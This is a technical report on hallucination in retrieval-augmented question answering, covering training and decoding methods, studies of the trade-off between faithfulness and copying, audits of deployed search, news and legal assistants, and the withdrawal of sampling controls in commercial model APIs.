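Training on question-and-answer pairs can make a model worse at using passages. *PrismRAG* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B directly on final answers and tested it on 12 benchmarks. The average score, which subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, fell from 78.4% to 73.1%. On HotpotQA it fell from 93% to 63%. This agrees with the experiment by Joren and colleagues, in which a smaller model stopped declining to answer after ordinary fine-tuning.

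*PrismRAG* reversed the average loss by using better training examples. It added distractors, passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer, and trained the model to plan its reasoning before answering. The average score rose to 83.8%. On CRAG, a benchmark of varied factual questions, correct answers rose from 59.1% to 62.1% and wrong ones fell from 24.9% to 22.9%. But the score on a set of financial questions fell from 83% to 71%.

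Training can also set how confident a model should be before it answers. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a reward of k for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p · k − (1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than 1/(k + 1). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if k = 1, and more than 80% likely if k = 0.25. The reward is for correctness, so the model can still earn it by answering from memory. *GRACE* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model for accuracy, support from the passages and declining to answer, all at the same time.

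Two older techniques deal with training examples whose answers go beyond their passages. Loss truncation drops the examples with the highest loss, which are those the model predicts least well. Suppose a reference answer about the Harrow Bridge has 12 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 90%. Its loss is 1.3. If the writer added the name of an architect the passage doesn't mention, in four more tokens with probabilities of 1% for the first and 90% for the rest, the loss would rise to 6.2 and the example would be dropped.

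Loss truncation would also remove faithful answers with unusual wording, because a paraphrase or an inference usually has a higher loss than an answer that copies the passage. It could therefore make a model more extractive as well as more faithful, and a team that uses it should check how much the model's answers copy from the passages.

Early stopping ends training before the model has fully learned its examples. The software saves versions of the model during training and keeps the one that scores best on a development set. Models tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual exceptions, so stopping early can keep a model from memorizing names and dates that its passages don't support. It is less likely to prevent errors that follow a pattern common to many examples, such as adding an architect's name to answers about bridges. If answers with those additions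 score well on the development set, the scores will not reveal the problem.

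## Studies of the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness

Several decoding and training methods make answers more faithful, but this may be partly because they make the model copy more. Researchers have had people judge outputs with different levels of copying to measure this effect. The earliest of these studies used news summaries and models that are very small by today's standards.

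### Sentences by amount of copying

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) sorted summary sentences by how a model had built them. A sentence could be an exact copy of a source sentence, a continuous part of one, a source sentence with some words deleted, or a fusion of pieces from several source sentences. The rest used new wording or mixed the source's words more freely.

The training data affected copying more than the model's design did. One of the five models, a pointer-generator network, has a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source. It copied 70% of its sentences from the source, either as a whole sentence or a continuous part of one, when trained on CNN/DM, but none when trained on XSum, where 91% of its trigrams (three-word runs) did not appear in the source.

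People then judged 200 sentences from each combination of model and dataset. Durmus and colleagues left out sentences that made no sense and sentences copied whole or as one continuous span from the source, which are almost always faithful.

| Model | CNN/DM: new trigrams | CNN/DM: judged faithful | XSum: new trigrams | XSum: judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% | 97% | 40% |
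| BertSum | 39% | 95% | 98% | 61% |
| BottomUp | 42% | 64% | not tested | not tested |
| FastRL | 50% | 68% | not tested | not tested |
| TConv | not tested | not tested | 99% | 39% |

The two models in both halves of the table were 30 and 34 points less faithful on XSum, where they copied far less. But the datasets differ in more than copying, because models also learn to add unsupported details from XSum's reference summaries.

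The table also shows that systems that copied more did not always make fewer errors. On CNN/DM, BertSum used three times as many new trigrams as the pointer-generator network and was still much more faithful. On XSum, the two copied about equally little, and BertSum was 20 points ahead on faithfulness. BertSum was the only one of the five systems that started from a pretrained language model, which probably explains much of its lead.

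Even a sentence made entirely of copied words can be wrong. One article reported the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898. In BottomUp's summary, she "has died on March 5, 1898". Every word is in the article, and the only new word pair is "died on", where the model joined two fragments.

### One model at several levels of copying

To separate the effect of copying from that of the training data, an experimenter has to vary the copying within a single model. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with a decoding setting. For every run of f words that a summary copies, the decoder multiplies the summary's probability by

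2^(−f²/h²)

where h is the length at which a copied run halves the probability. With h = 4, copying eight words in a row divides the probability by 16, but copying two separate runs of four words divides it by only 4. The penalty therefore falls mainly on long copied passages. Dividing by the same factor instead turns the penalty into a reward for copying.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to BART models trained on CNN/DM, XSum and Multi-News, in which professional editors summarize groups of articles. They collected judgments of 10,200 summaries, 600 for each of 17 combinations of model and setting. Three crowd workers judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. The researchers called the result factuality, which corresponds to faithfulness in this report. They measured abstractiveness with MINT, which is 0 when a summary copies sentences in their original order and approaches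 100 as the overlap with the source disappears.

| Setting | CNN/DM: MINT | CNN/DM: faithful | XSum: MINT | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8% | 74.5 | 51.7% |
| No reward or penalty | 17.6 | 91.2% | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| Penalty for copying, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0% | 84.0 | 43.7% |
| Penalty for copying, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7% | 88.3 | 40.7% |

Faithfulness fell with every step away from the source's wording. On CNN/DM, it fell 4 points over the first 26-point rise in abstractiveness from the default setting, and 10 points over the next 27. The milder penalty may have improved the summaries overall, because raters found its version more informative in 46.5% of their judgments and favored the default in 36.5%.

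Two summaries of an article about a panda cub at the National Zoo show how such errors arise. The cub made its debut on a Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. The first summary, with a MINT abstractiveness score of 67, reported this correctly. The second, with a score of 80, said that the cub was born that Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

Dreyer and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at a MINT score of 50. The estimates were 84.4% for the CNN/DM model and 56.7% for the XSum model, although the latter required extrapolating slightly beyond the measured points. This gap of 28 percentage points at equal copying is strong evidence that training affects faithfulness beyond changing how much a model copies.

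A comparison of two Multi-News models hints at the reason. Both trained on the same reference summaries, but one received the first 800 words of each group of articles and the other only the first 500, so the shorter input lacked more of the details in the references. At the fixed level of copying, the 500-word model scored 64.4% and the 800-word model 68.9%, as one would expect if models learn from their references to add details that the input lacks.

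For comparing single outputs, Dreyer and colleagues proposed a weighted average of faithfulness F and abstractiveness A:

adjusted score = (2F + A) / 3

On CNN/DM, a pointer-generator network was slightly more faithful than BART (92.5% vs. 91.2%), but it copied nearly all of its text from the source. When the scores are adjusted for abstractiveness, BART is ahead (66.4 vs. 63.5).

The adjusted score has a serious weakness as a guide to tuning. Adding the stronger penalty to the CNN/DM model raises its adjusted score from 66.7 to 74.7, but also raises the share of unfaithful sentences from 9% to 23%. The default setting would score higher if faithfulness had a weight of 4 instead of 2. A medical service would presumably want an even higher weight. Comparing systems at a fixed level of copying avoids having to choose a weight.

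### A curve for comparison

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of comparison into a test for new methods. Their main examples came from Gigaword, a dataset for training models to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. They divided the training examples into four groups by coverage, the share of the headline's words that come from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group without trying to improve faithfulness.

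Three annotators judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. The four results form a curve of expected faithfulness at each level of copying. A new method is an improvement only if its faithfulness is above the curve at its level of copying.

The table also estimates the curve for each of the other systems, using a straight line between the two nearest groups. One of these systems uses loss truncation, and another trains only on the parts of each reference that the DAE metric classifies as supported.

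| System | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive group | 50.3% | 71.8% | | |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | | |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | | |
| Most extractive group | 86.9% | 89.2% | | |
| All training examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
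| Learned selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE training both made the ordinary model more faithful, but they also made it copy more. Ladhak and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from the extra copying. The Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, and at that end of the trade-off curve such an increase goes with a gain of only about 0.6 points in faithfulness. Faithfulness rose by 3.8 points, so copying alone explains little of the improvement. But training on more extractive examples would have worked at least as well. With 200 articles per system, differences of two or three points could also be noise.

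Ladhak and colleagues then asked whether a system could be both more abstractive and more faithful. They first ran oracle experiments, which use the human judgments to choose among finished headlines. In one, they compared the headlines from the four models trained on separate groups and, for each article, chose the most abstractive one that people had judged faithful. The chosen headlines were 98% faithful, with a coverage of only 63.6%. This result is somewhat optimistic, because the same judgments were used to select the headlines and to score them. Still, at least one of the four models had nearly always produced a faithful headline, often a fairly abstractive one.

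A real system has no human judgments available, so the learned selector used a classifier instead. Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned the FactCC metric on the judgments they had collected, and the selector chose the most abstractive headline that scored above a threshold. It was slightly more faithful than the ordinary model and had much lower coverage, which puts it above the curve. But the oracle was 14 points more faithful at almost the same coverage. Most of the possible gain was lost because the classifier couldn't reliably identify faithful headlines.

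A version of the selector tuned to be more cautious reached 88.0% faithfulness at 79.9% coverage, almost exactly on the curve. The selector's advantage therefore disappeared near the extractive end, where there was less room for improvement.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Changing a system's settings can reduce hallucination by making the model copy more from the retrieved passages, which moves the system along its trade-off curve between faithfulness and abstractiveness. It can also shift the curve, so that the model makes fewer errors at the same level of copying. A single change can do both.

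A team can apply the test to its own question-answering system. It first needs a curve, which it can get by adding prompt instructions to stay closer to the passages' wording. Suppose 12% of the current system's answers contain an unsupported claim at 60% coverage. With the added instructions, the rate falls to 9% at 70% coverage and 6% at 80%. The team is considering two new configurations, A and B.

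| Configuration | Coverage | Answers with an unsupported claim | Current system at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 12% | 12% |
| A | 75% | 8% | 7.5% |
| B | 62% | 9% | 11.4% |

Configuration A has the lowest error rate, but the current system's would be slightly lower if it were instructed to copy as much as A does. Configuration B is the real improvement, although its error rate is higher than A's. Only 0.6 points of its 3-point reduction come from extra copying, and the other 2.4 come from making fewer errors at the same level of copying. If B responds to prompt instructions as the current system does, its error rate would be about 5% at A's level of copying.

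A difference of 2.4 points is hard to measure. The team would need about 2,500 independent answers at each of the two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the systems at equal coverage helps when an automatic evaluator does the scoring, because any bias against paraphrases affects both systems about equally.

Most recent work on answers from retrieved passages deliberately increases copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, noticed that among the six models in RAGTruth, those that copied more hallucinated less. This is weak evidence about copying itself because the models also differ in size and training, so the researchers also tried prompts that make the same model copy more. One prompt selects relevant sentences from the passages and puts them in order. In another, a second instance of the model criticizes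 the draft, and the first revises it until enough of the text is copied.

With DeepSeek-V3 on the RAGTruth questions, the MiniCheck entailment score rose from 56.4 with an ordinary prompt to 75.5 with ordered sentences and 77.1 with revision. The ordered sentences read badly, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) of 59.1, compared with 27.5 for the ordinary prompt and 22.6 for the revised answers. Revision evidently avoids the worst harm that copying does to readability. But entailment models tend to give copied wording higher scores, and Long and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal levels of copying, so the improvement may come entirely from more copying rather than a better trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness.

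Their training method has better evidence of a shift. Long and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer high-copying answers, using only 365 questions and their passages. They then tested it on multiple-choice questions whose passages contained deliberate falsehoods. The trained model chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the untrained model when prompted to follow the passage. The model picked an option rather than writing an answer, so extra copying can't directly explain the gain. Two thirds of the training questions came from the same benchmark as these test questions, but the share of answers that followed the passage also rose from 51.5% to 83.6% on the simplest ConFiQA questions, none of which were in the training data.

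Decoding can push in the same direction. *BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) adds a fixed bonus to any token that would complete a token pair from the source. If the bridge passage contains "in 1932", the year gets the bonus after the model has written "in". For Llama 3.1 8B the bonus was 3, which raises a token's probability relative to tokens without the bonus by a factor of about 20. People judged the resulting news summaries more faithful and no less readable. But if the passage also mentioned work that began "in 1928", both years would get the same bonus, so the method couldn't help the model choose between them. Because the method rewards the source's wording, it is especially important to compare faithfulness at equal levels of copying.

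### From quotations to free answers

Summaries don't address two needs in question answering, where a user wants an answer to a particular question and may want to check it. Worledge and colleagues studied both needs at five levels, from quotation to free composition. The first level was a list of source excerpts, like a page of search results, and the second was an answer built from word-for-word quotations. The other three were a paraphrase, an entailed answer and an abstractive answer that could contain additional claims.

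GPT-4 composed the quoted answers from the excerpts and then rewrote each one to produce the other three versions, so all four started from the same material. The 480 questions included ordinary Google queries, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that required combining facts, and medical questions.

Thirty-one crowd workers evaluated the answers. They rated each whole answer from 1 to 3 for fluency and for perceived utility, which covered relevance, conciseness and style. They also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the cited quotations supported every claim, and the researchers timed them. No worker checked citations for the same question at two different levels.

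Fluency and perceived utility rose as the answers became more abstractive. When a quoted answer was rated below the top for utility, the paraphrase got the top rating in 65% of cases and the entailed answer in 90%. Some of that improvement may be due to chance, since the comparison starts from answers with low ratings. Entailed answers were also much shorter, averaging 33 words, compared with 57 for quoted answers and 60 for paraphrases.

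The benefit of moving beyond quotation depended on the question. For questions that require combining facts, paraphrased answers were no more useful than quoted ones, but entailed answers were more useful because they could state the conclusion. Medical answers also improved between paraphrase and entailment, because they became more concise. Explanations for third-graders improved both from quotation to paraphrase and from paraphrase to entailment, since each step made the language simpler.

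However, answers became harder to verify as they moved further from quotation. Workers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although a paraphrase is meant to add and remove nothing. In a sample that Worledge and colleagues examined by hand, 3 of 1,383 citations in quoted answers failed to support any claim in their sentence, compared with 23 of 998 in entailed answers. The problem in entailed answers was usually a claim more specific than its source.

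All three errors in the quoted answers came from quotations taken out of context. One answer quoted the statement that the right to property in India is "not a Fundamental Right", which in the source was one of the statements in a multiple-choice question that students had to mark as true or false. A quotation can also leave out the answer. When asked who played Jack's mother in the series *30 Rock*, the system quoted a sentence that began with "she had a recurring role" and did not name the actress, Elaine Stritch.

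The largest differences in the study are less relevant to tuning. Compared with the lists of excerpts, a further set of GPT-4 answers scored more than 200% higher on perceived utility, but the share of fully supported sentences fell by more than half, to 43.4%. GPT-4 wrote those answers without any passages, and separate software looked for citations afterwards. This shows the danger of adding citations to answers written from memory, which differs from letting a model reword passages in its prompt.

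### Forced quotation

At the extractive end of the trade-off, a system can force the model to quote accurately. Asking for quotations is not enough, because a language model generates the words inside quotation marks in the same way as any others. In one test, Qwen3 4B answered a question about who could become an air traffic controller by quoting "anyone in the general public", where the passage had only "anyone".

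*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained hybrid decoding to ensure that text in brackets is copied exactly from a retrieved passage. The model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. The decoder then allows only a closing bracket or tokens that continue a run of text found in one of the passages, by setting the probability of every other token to zero. After the closing bracket, the model writes freely again.

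The table compares this with the same models under a prompt that merely asks for bracketed quotations. The figures are averages over four question sets, two medical and one about aerospace. An answer counts as exact if its quoted text is identical to the expected answer.

| Model | Verbatim quotations: prompt only | Verbatim: constrained | Exact answers: prompt only | Exact: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
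| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100% | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 63.9% | 98.5% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100% | 32.8% | 32.6% |

The constraint almost eliminated misquotation. The few remaining cases occurred when a model produced the bracket and the first letter as a single token, which didn't trigger the constraint. Word overlap with the reference answers hardly changed, so the effect on fluency was probably small, though no human raters judged the answers. Average response times roughly doubled, from 1.3–1.6 seconds to about 3 seconds, and rose to more than 6 seconds on the questions with the longest passages.

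The share of exact answers changed much less than the share of verbatim quotations. The share of exact answers is low partly because one set of questions expects whole sentences, which a short quotation can't match. An accurate quotation can also answer the wrong question. Signé and colleagues tested another method, NEST, which copies text mainly to save time. With Qwen3, 99% of its copied fragments were verbatim, but only 5% of its answers were exact. When the passage said 117 aircraft, NEST copied a single digit and gave the number as 11.

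The guarantee also covers only the text inside the brackets. A system with constrained decoding could still quote a passage exactly but invent the bridge's designer: "Edith Marlow designed the Harrow Bridge, which [opened in 1932]." The model also decides where a quotation stops, so it could leave out the source's next sentence, which says that the bridge collapsed in 1951.

Forced quotation is most useful where the exact wording matters. Signé and colleagues, some of whom work for an Airbus company, designed it for aircraft maintenance, where a mechanic who follows a paraphrase of an approved procedure may no longer comply with it. For other uses, software could instead check each quotation against the passages after the model has finished and reject any answer that misquotes them.

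### Whether the trade-off is necessary

Faithfulness, as defined, does not require copying. "Work on the Harrow Bridge lasted four years; the bridge opened in 1932" is as faithful as the original sentence, although half of its word pairs are new. The oracle experiment suggests that headlines, too, can normally be faithful without much copying, since selecting from only four candidates was enough to reach 98% faithfulness with fairly low coverage.

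Names, dates and quantities have few substitutes, and a legal or technical term may have none. If the penalty for copying kept rising, a system would eventually have to replace such words with less accurate ones. These replacements may partly explain why faithfulness fell more steeply at the stronger penalty on CNN/DM.

Short of that limit, the trade-off depends on how well a model can tell whether a rewording preserves the meaning. Copying a continuous passage doesn't require this ability, so better models should have flatter curves. On XSum, for example, BART was faithful in 45% of cases and the older BertSum in 37%, at almost the same level of abstractiveness. The human-judged curves come from summaries written by BART, a 2019 model. The slope is probably much smaller for current chat models answering from retrieved passages, but measuring it would require a new study.

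Even a perfect paraphrase takes longer to compare with its source than a quotation does, so abstractive answers would still be slower to check if models improved. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, annotators also agreed less often about the faithfulness of the highly abstractive XSum sentences than about those from CNN/DM. Readers are therefore more likely to miss the errors that remain in abstractive answers.

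How much faithfulness to give up for abstraction depends on the reader. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for a lawyer searching case documents, because the text is already usable and the lawyer will draw the conclusions. A patient reading a medical record may need simpler words than the record uses, but patients are poorly placed to notice errors in a simplified version. For such uses, Worledge and colleagues recommend paraphrased or entailed answers that an expert checks.

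## Deployed systems and the settings their operators can change

The experiments so far changed one part of a system and held the rest fixed. Audits test products as users find them, with passages, prompts and decoding settings that the company chose and usually doesn't publish. They indicate how often errors reach users, but not which setting causes them. Operators who build on commercial models can also change fewer settings than before, because Anthropic and Google no longer let them choose a temperature for several recent models.

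### Search engines and news assistants

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four commercial search engines that write their own answers. In early 2023 they sent each engine the same 1,450 queries, which ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers compared the answers with the cited web pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

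In the first figure, a sentence without a citation counted as unsupported even if a retrieved page contained the claim, and YouChat often gave no citations. The figure is therefore not a faithfulness rate. The second figure is closer to one, but it covers only claims that had a citation.

The table also includes BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and here measure copying as the overlap between a sentence and the source text that supports it.

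| Engine | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 22.3 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Bing Chat stayed closest to its sources and had the most reliable citations, but it was rated the least useful. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question. Liu and colleagues see this as the trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness. Across the engines, citation reliability correlated at −0.96 with usefulness and 0.80 with similarity to the source.

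However, each of these correlations is based on only four averages. Four unrelated points would show a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in five by chance. The link with copying also depends entirely on Bing Chat, since among the other three engines, Perplexity copied least and had the most reliable citations. The audit is consistent with the controlled studies of the trade-off but adds little evidence to them.

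*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on 30 common news questions in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing issue in 31% and a significant accuracy issue in 20%.

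Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other systems. This category is broader than hallucination because it also includes answers that give no source. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, which may have encouraged some of the false attributions.

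The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, or 0.5%. Results varied widely by topic. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Facts about the second topic were changing from day to day, so even an answer faithful to its sources could be out of date.

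### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

A newer audit suggests that answers can become more accurate and harder to verify at the same time. The AI company Oumi studied AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results. According to Search Engine Land, Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their linked pages rose from 37% to 56%.

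Multiplying these figures gives the share of searches in which a user got a correct answer and could confirm it from the links. That share fell from about 54% to 40%. This is a large loss of faithfulness by the strict standard, though most users would probably prefer the February version. A Google spokesperson said the study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*.

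Part of the unsupported share may come from errors by the checker. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, compared a classifier published by Oumi with human coders on 100 statements, and they agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders marked the statement as supported and the classifier marked it as unsupported. If Oumi's own analysis used a similar model, its unsupported shares are probably too high. A constant bias would not explain the rise between October and February, but part of the rise could be classifier error if Gemini 3 paraphrases more, because such classifiers tend to reject paraphrases more often than copied text.

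The medical audit also had to leave out about half of the statements it identified, because it could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 against a cited page. One unsupported statement advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) was larger and used software to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims. When people checked a sample, nearly all the extracted claims were accurate, but the software had missed about a sixth of the facts in the text, so a rate per claim excludes those facts.

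### Legal research tools

Legal research companies have marketed retrieval as a way to eliminate hallucination, and LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products on 202 preregistered legal queries and scored every answer by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one query in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

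The two lower hallucination rates, for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, are similar only when all queries are counted. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer or cited nothing for 62% of queries, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among the remaining answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support its claims. This differs from the strict standard, because an answer that accurately repeats an overruled case is faithful to its passage but wrong about the law. Other errors were misreadings; for example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' ownership of what they created in the game *Second Life*, when the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant.

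Because the products list the documents they retrieve, the researchers could often work out a likely cause for a hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. A hallucination could have several causes, so the percentages overlap. Still, Lexis+ AI would probably benefit more from better search, and Westlaw from a better model or prompt.

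Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If both tools made independent errors at the same rate per word, a tool that hallucinates in 17% of its 219-word answers would hallucinate in about 26% of 350-word answers. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap between their hallucination rates.

### A Korean financial chatbot

Outsiders ran the audits above and chose their own questions. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides rare figures from inside a service, taken from a field test of a deployed chatbot that answers finance questions in Korean. Human assessors evaluated 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 for errors of some kind, including outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224 (51.6%).

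To estimate a rate for the whole service, Cho and colleagues assumed that the same share of all the flagged answers were hallucinations:

960 × 224/434 ≈ 495 hallucinated answers

495/2,265 ≈ 21.9%

If the 434 inspected answers were a random sample, the sampling error would be only about ±1.5 percentage points. But if the experts began with the answers that looked most like hallucinations, the estimate is too high. The confirmed cases alone make up 9.9% of all answers, and if every uninspected flagged answer were also a hallucination, the rate would be 33.1%. The estimate also assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged answers contained a hallucination. If 5% of them did, it would rise by almost three points.

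The definition of hallucination also included answers that missed the point of the question and refusals to answer when the passages contained the answer, though neither adds anything unsupported. Excluding both lowers the estimate to about 18.8%.

| Type of error | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported detail or opinion | 82 | 37% |
| Answering when the passages lack the answer | 65 | 29% |
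| Contradicting the passages or the earlier conversation | 45 | 20% |
| Missing the point of the question | 21 | 9% |
| Refusing when the passages contain the answer | 11 | 5% |

The first two rows make up about two thirds of the cases, so additions were a much bigger problem for this service than misreadings. Better retrieval or a rule for declining to answer would be a more natural starting point than a lower temperature.

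### Why an audit cannot isolate a setting

Two products differ in their model, search method, document collection, prompt and decoding settings. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents a legal tool had retrieved, but not which passages reached the model, how many did, or what temperature the company used. The lower hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI could come from any of these differences.

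Comparing a product with its earlier version is also difficult, because more than one thing may have changed between tests. The share of BBC-rated news answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing, but the EBU and BBC used free versions of all the assistants in the second round and of only some in the first. When Oumi repeated its searches, Google had changed the model and possibly the search. Lexis+ AI began to give different answers while the legal study was still under way.

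The same version can also give different answers to the same question. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) notes that two identical searches a few seconds apart may produce one right answer and one wrong one. An audit that records only one answer to each question can estimate the average error rate, but it can't show whether a particular error is typical or due to chance.

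Unlike outsiders, a system's operator can replay a set of real questions with the same passages and change one setting. Which settings the operator can change depends on the company that provides the model.

### The withdrawal of sampling controls

Several recent commercial models no longer accept the decoding settings that most advice about hallucination begins with.

| Models | What happens to a custom temperature, top-p or top-k |
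|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | The request fails with an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores the value |
| OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 | Mostly not accepted; GPT-5.2 takes temperature and top-p with reasoning turned off |

Anthropic made the change with Claude Opus 4.7 and kept it for Opus 5. A request may still include the default value, but any other value returns an error. The migration guide's entry on the change gives no reason for it.

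Google says that its later model generations will return an error instead of ignoring the settings. It doesn't explain the change either, but it tells developers who want more predictable output to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing part of the prompt. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the values that the model uses in place of the developer's: a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. Frequency and presence penalties are off, and trying to set them already produces an error.

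The table's OpenAI information comes from *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum where users pooled their findings. One user had looked for an official overview and found none. The latest model the thread covers is GPT-5.2, so later models may differ.

One plausible reason for the withdrawal is that greedy decoding could cause endless loops, like those Roig observed, in the long chains of reasoning these models often write before they answer. A company might prefer to fix the temperature at a value that works well for the model. This is a guess, since neither Anthropic nor Google says so.

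An API that ignores a setting is riskier for operators than one that rejects it. Suppose a team runs a customer service system at temperature 0 and switches to Gemini 3.6 Flash without changing its code. The system will sample at temperature 1, and nothing will alert the team. In the earlier example, the passage gave the year as 1932, which had a probability of 77.4%, and greedy decoding always chose it. With Google's fixed values, the top-p filter would remove only the least likely year, and the model would give a wrong year about 21% of the time.

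Real models are usually much more certain than that about a date given in a retrieved passage, and temperature had only small effects on hallucination in the experiments on recent chat models. Losing control over temperature is therefore probably a minor problem for most systems. It matters more for a team that needs the same answer every time, for example to investigate a complaint, although even temperature 0 never fully guaranteed identical answers.

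Google has also stopped letting developers write the beginning of the model's answer. Developers used this mainly to suppress introductions or force a format, but they could also use it to make an answer open with a quotation from a passage. They now have to request the quotation in an instruction, which the model may not follow.

Operators of open-weight models keep all these controls because they run the decoding software themselves. With programs such as vLLM or Transformers, they can still set the temperature and penalties, and they can use the contrastive decoders or forced quotation. A team that wants contrastive decoding or forced quotation will have to choose an open-weight model.

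### Settings that remain

The main new control is reasoning effort, which sets roughly how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic offers five levels for Opus 5, from low to max, with high as the default. Google calls its version the thinking level and sets it to medium by default for Gemini 3.6 Flash and to minimal for the cheaper Flash-Lite.

Anthropic says that lowering the effort setting in Opus 5 reduces the model's reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the text users see. To control length, it recommends asking for a concise answer or a target length. Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than Opus 4.8, and longer answers tend to contain more claims. Upgrading from Opus 4.8 could therefore raise the hallucination rate per answer even if the rate per claim stays the same.

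For Opus 5, the maximum length covers both the reasoning and the answer, and reasoning is on by default. A limit that was ample for an earlier model without reasoning might now cut off an answer before its last qualification.

Operators can now use instructions to control some of what they used to control through decoding settings. Telling a model to rely on the retrieved passages or decline to answer has measurable effects, including unwanted refusals. Older prompts may need revision. For Opus 5, Anthropic advises removing general instructions to double-check work, because the model already does this and checks too much when told to. This advice doesn't apply to instructions to use only the retrieved passages, which serve a different purpose.

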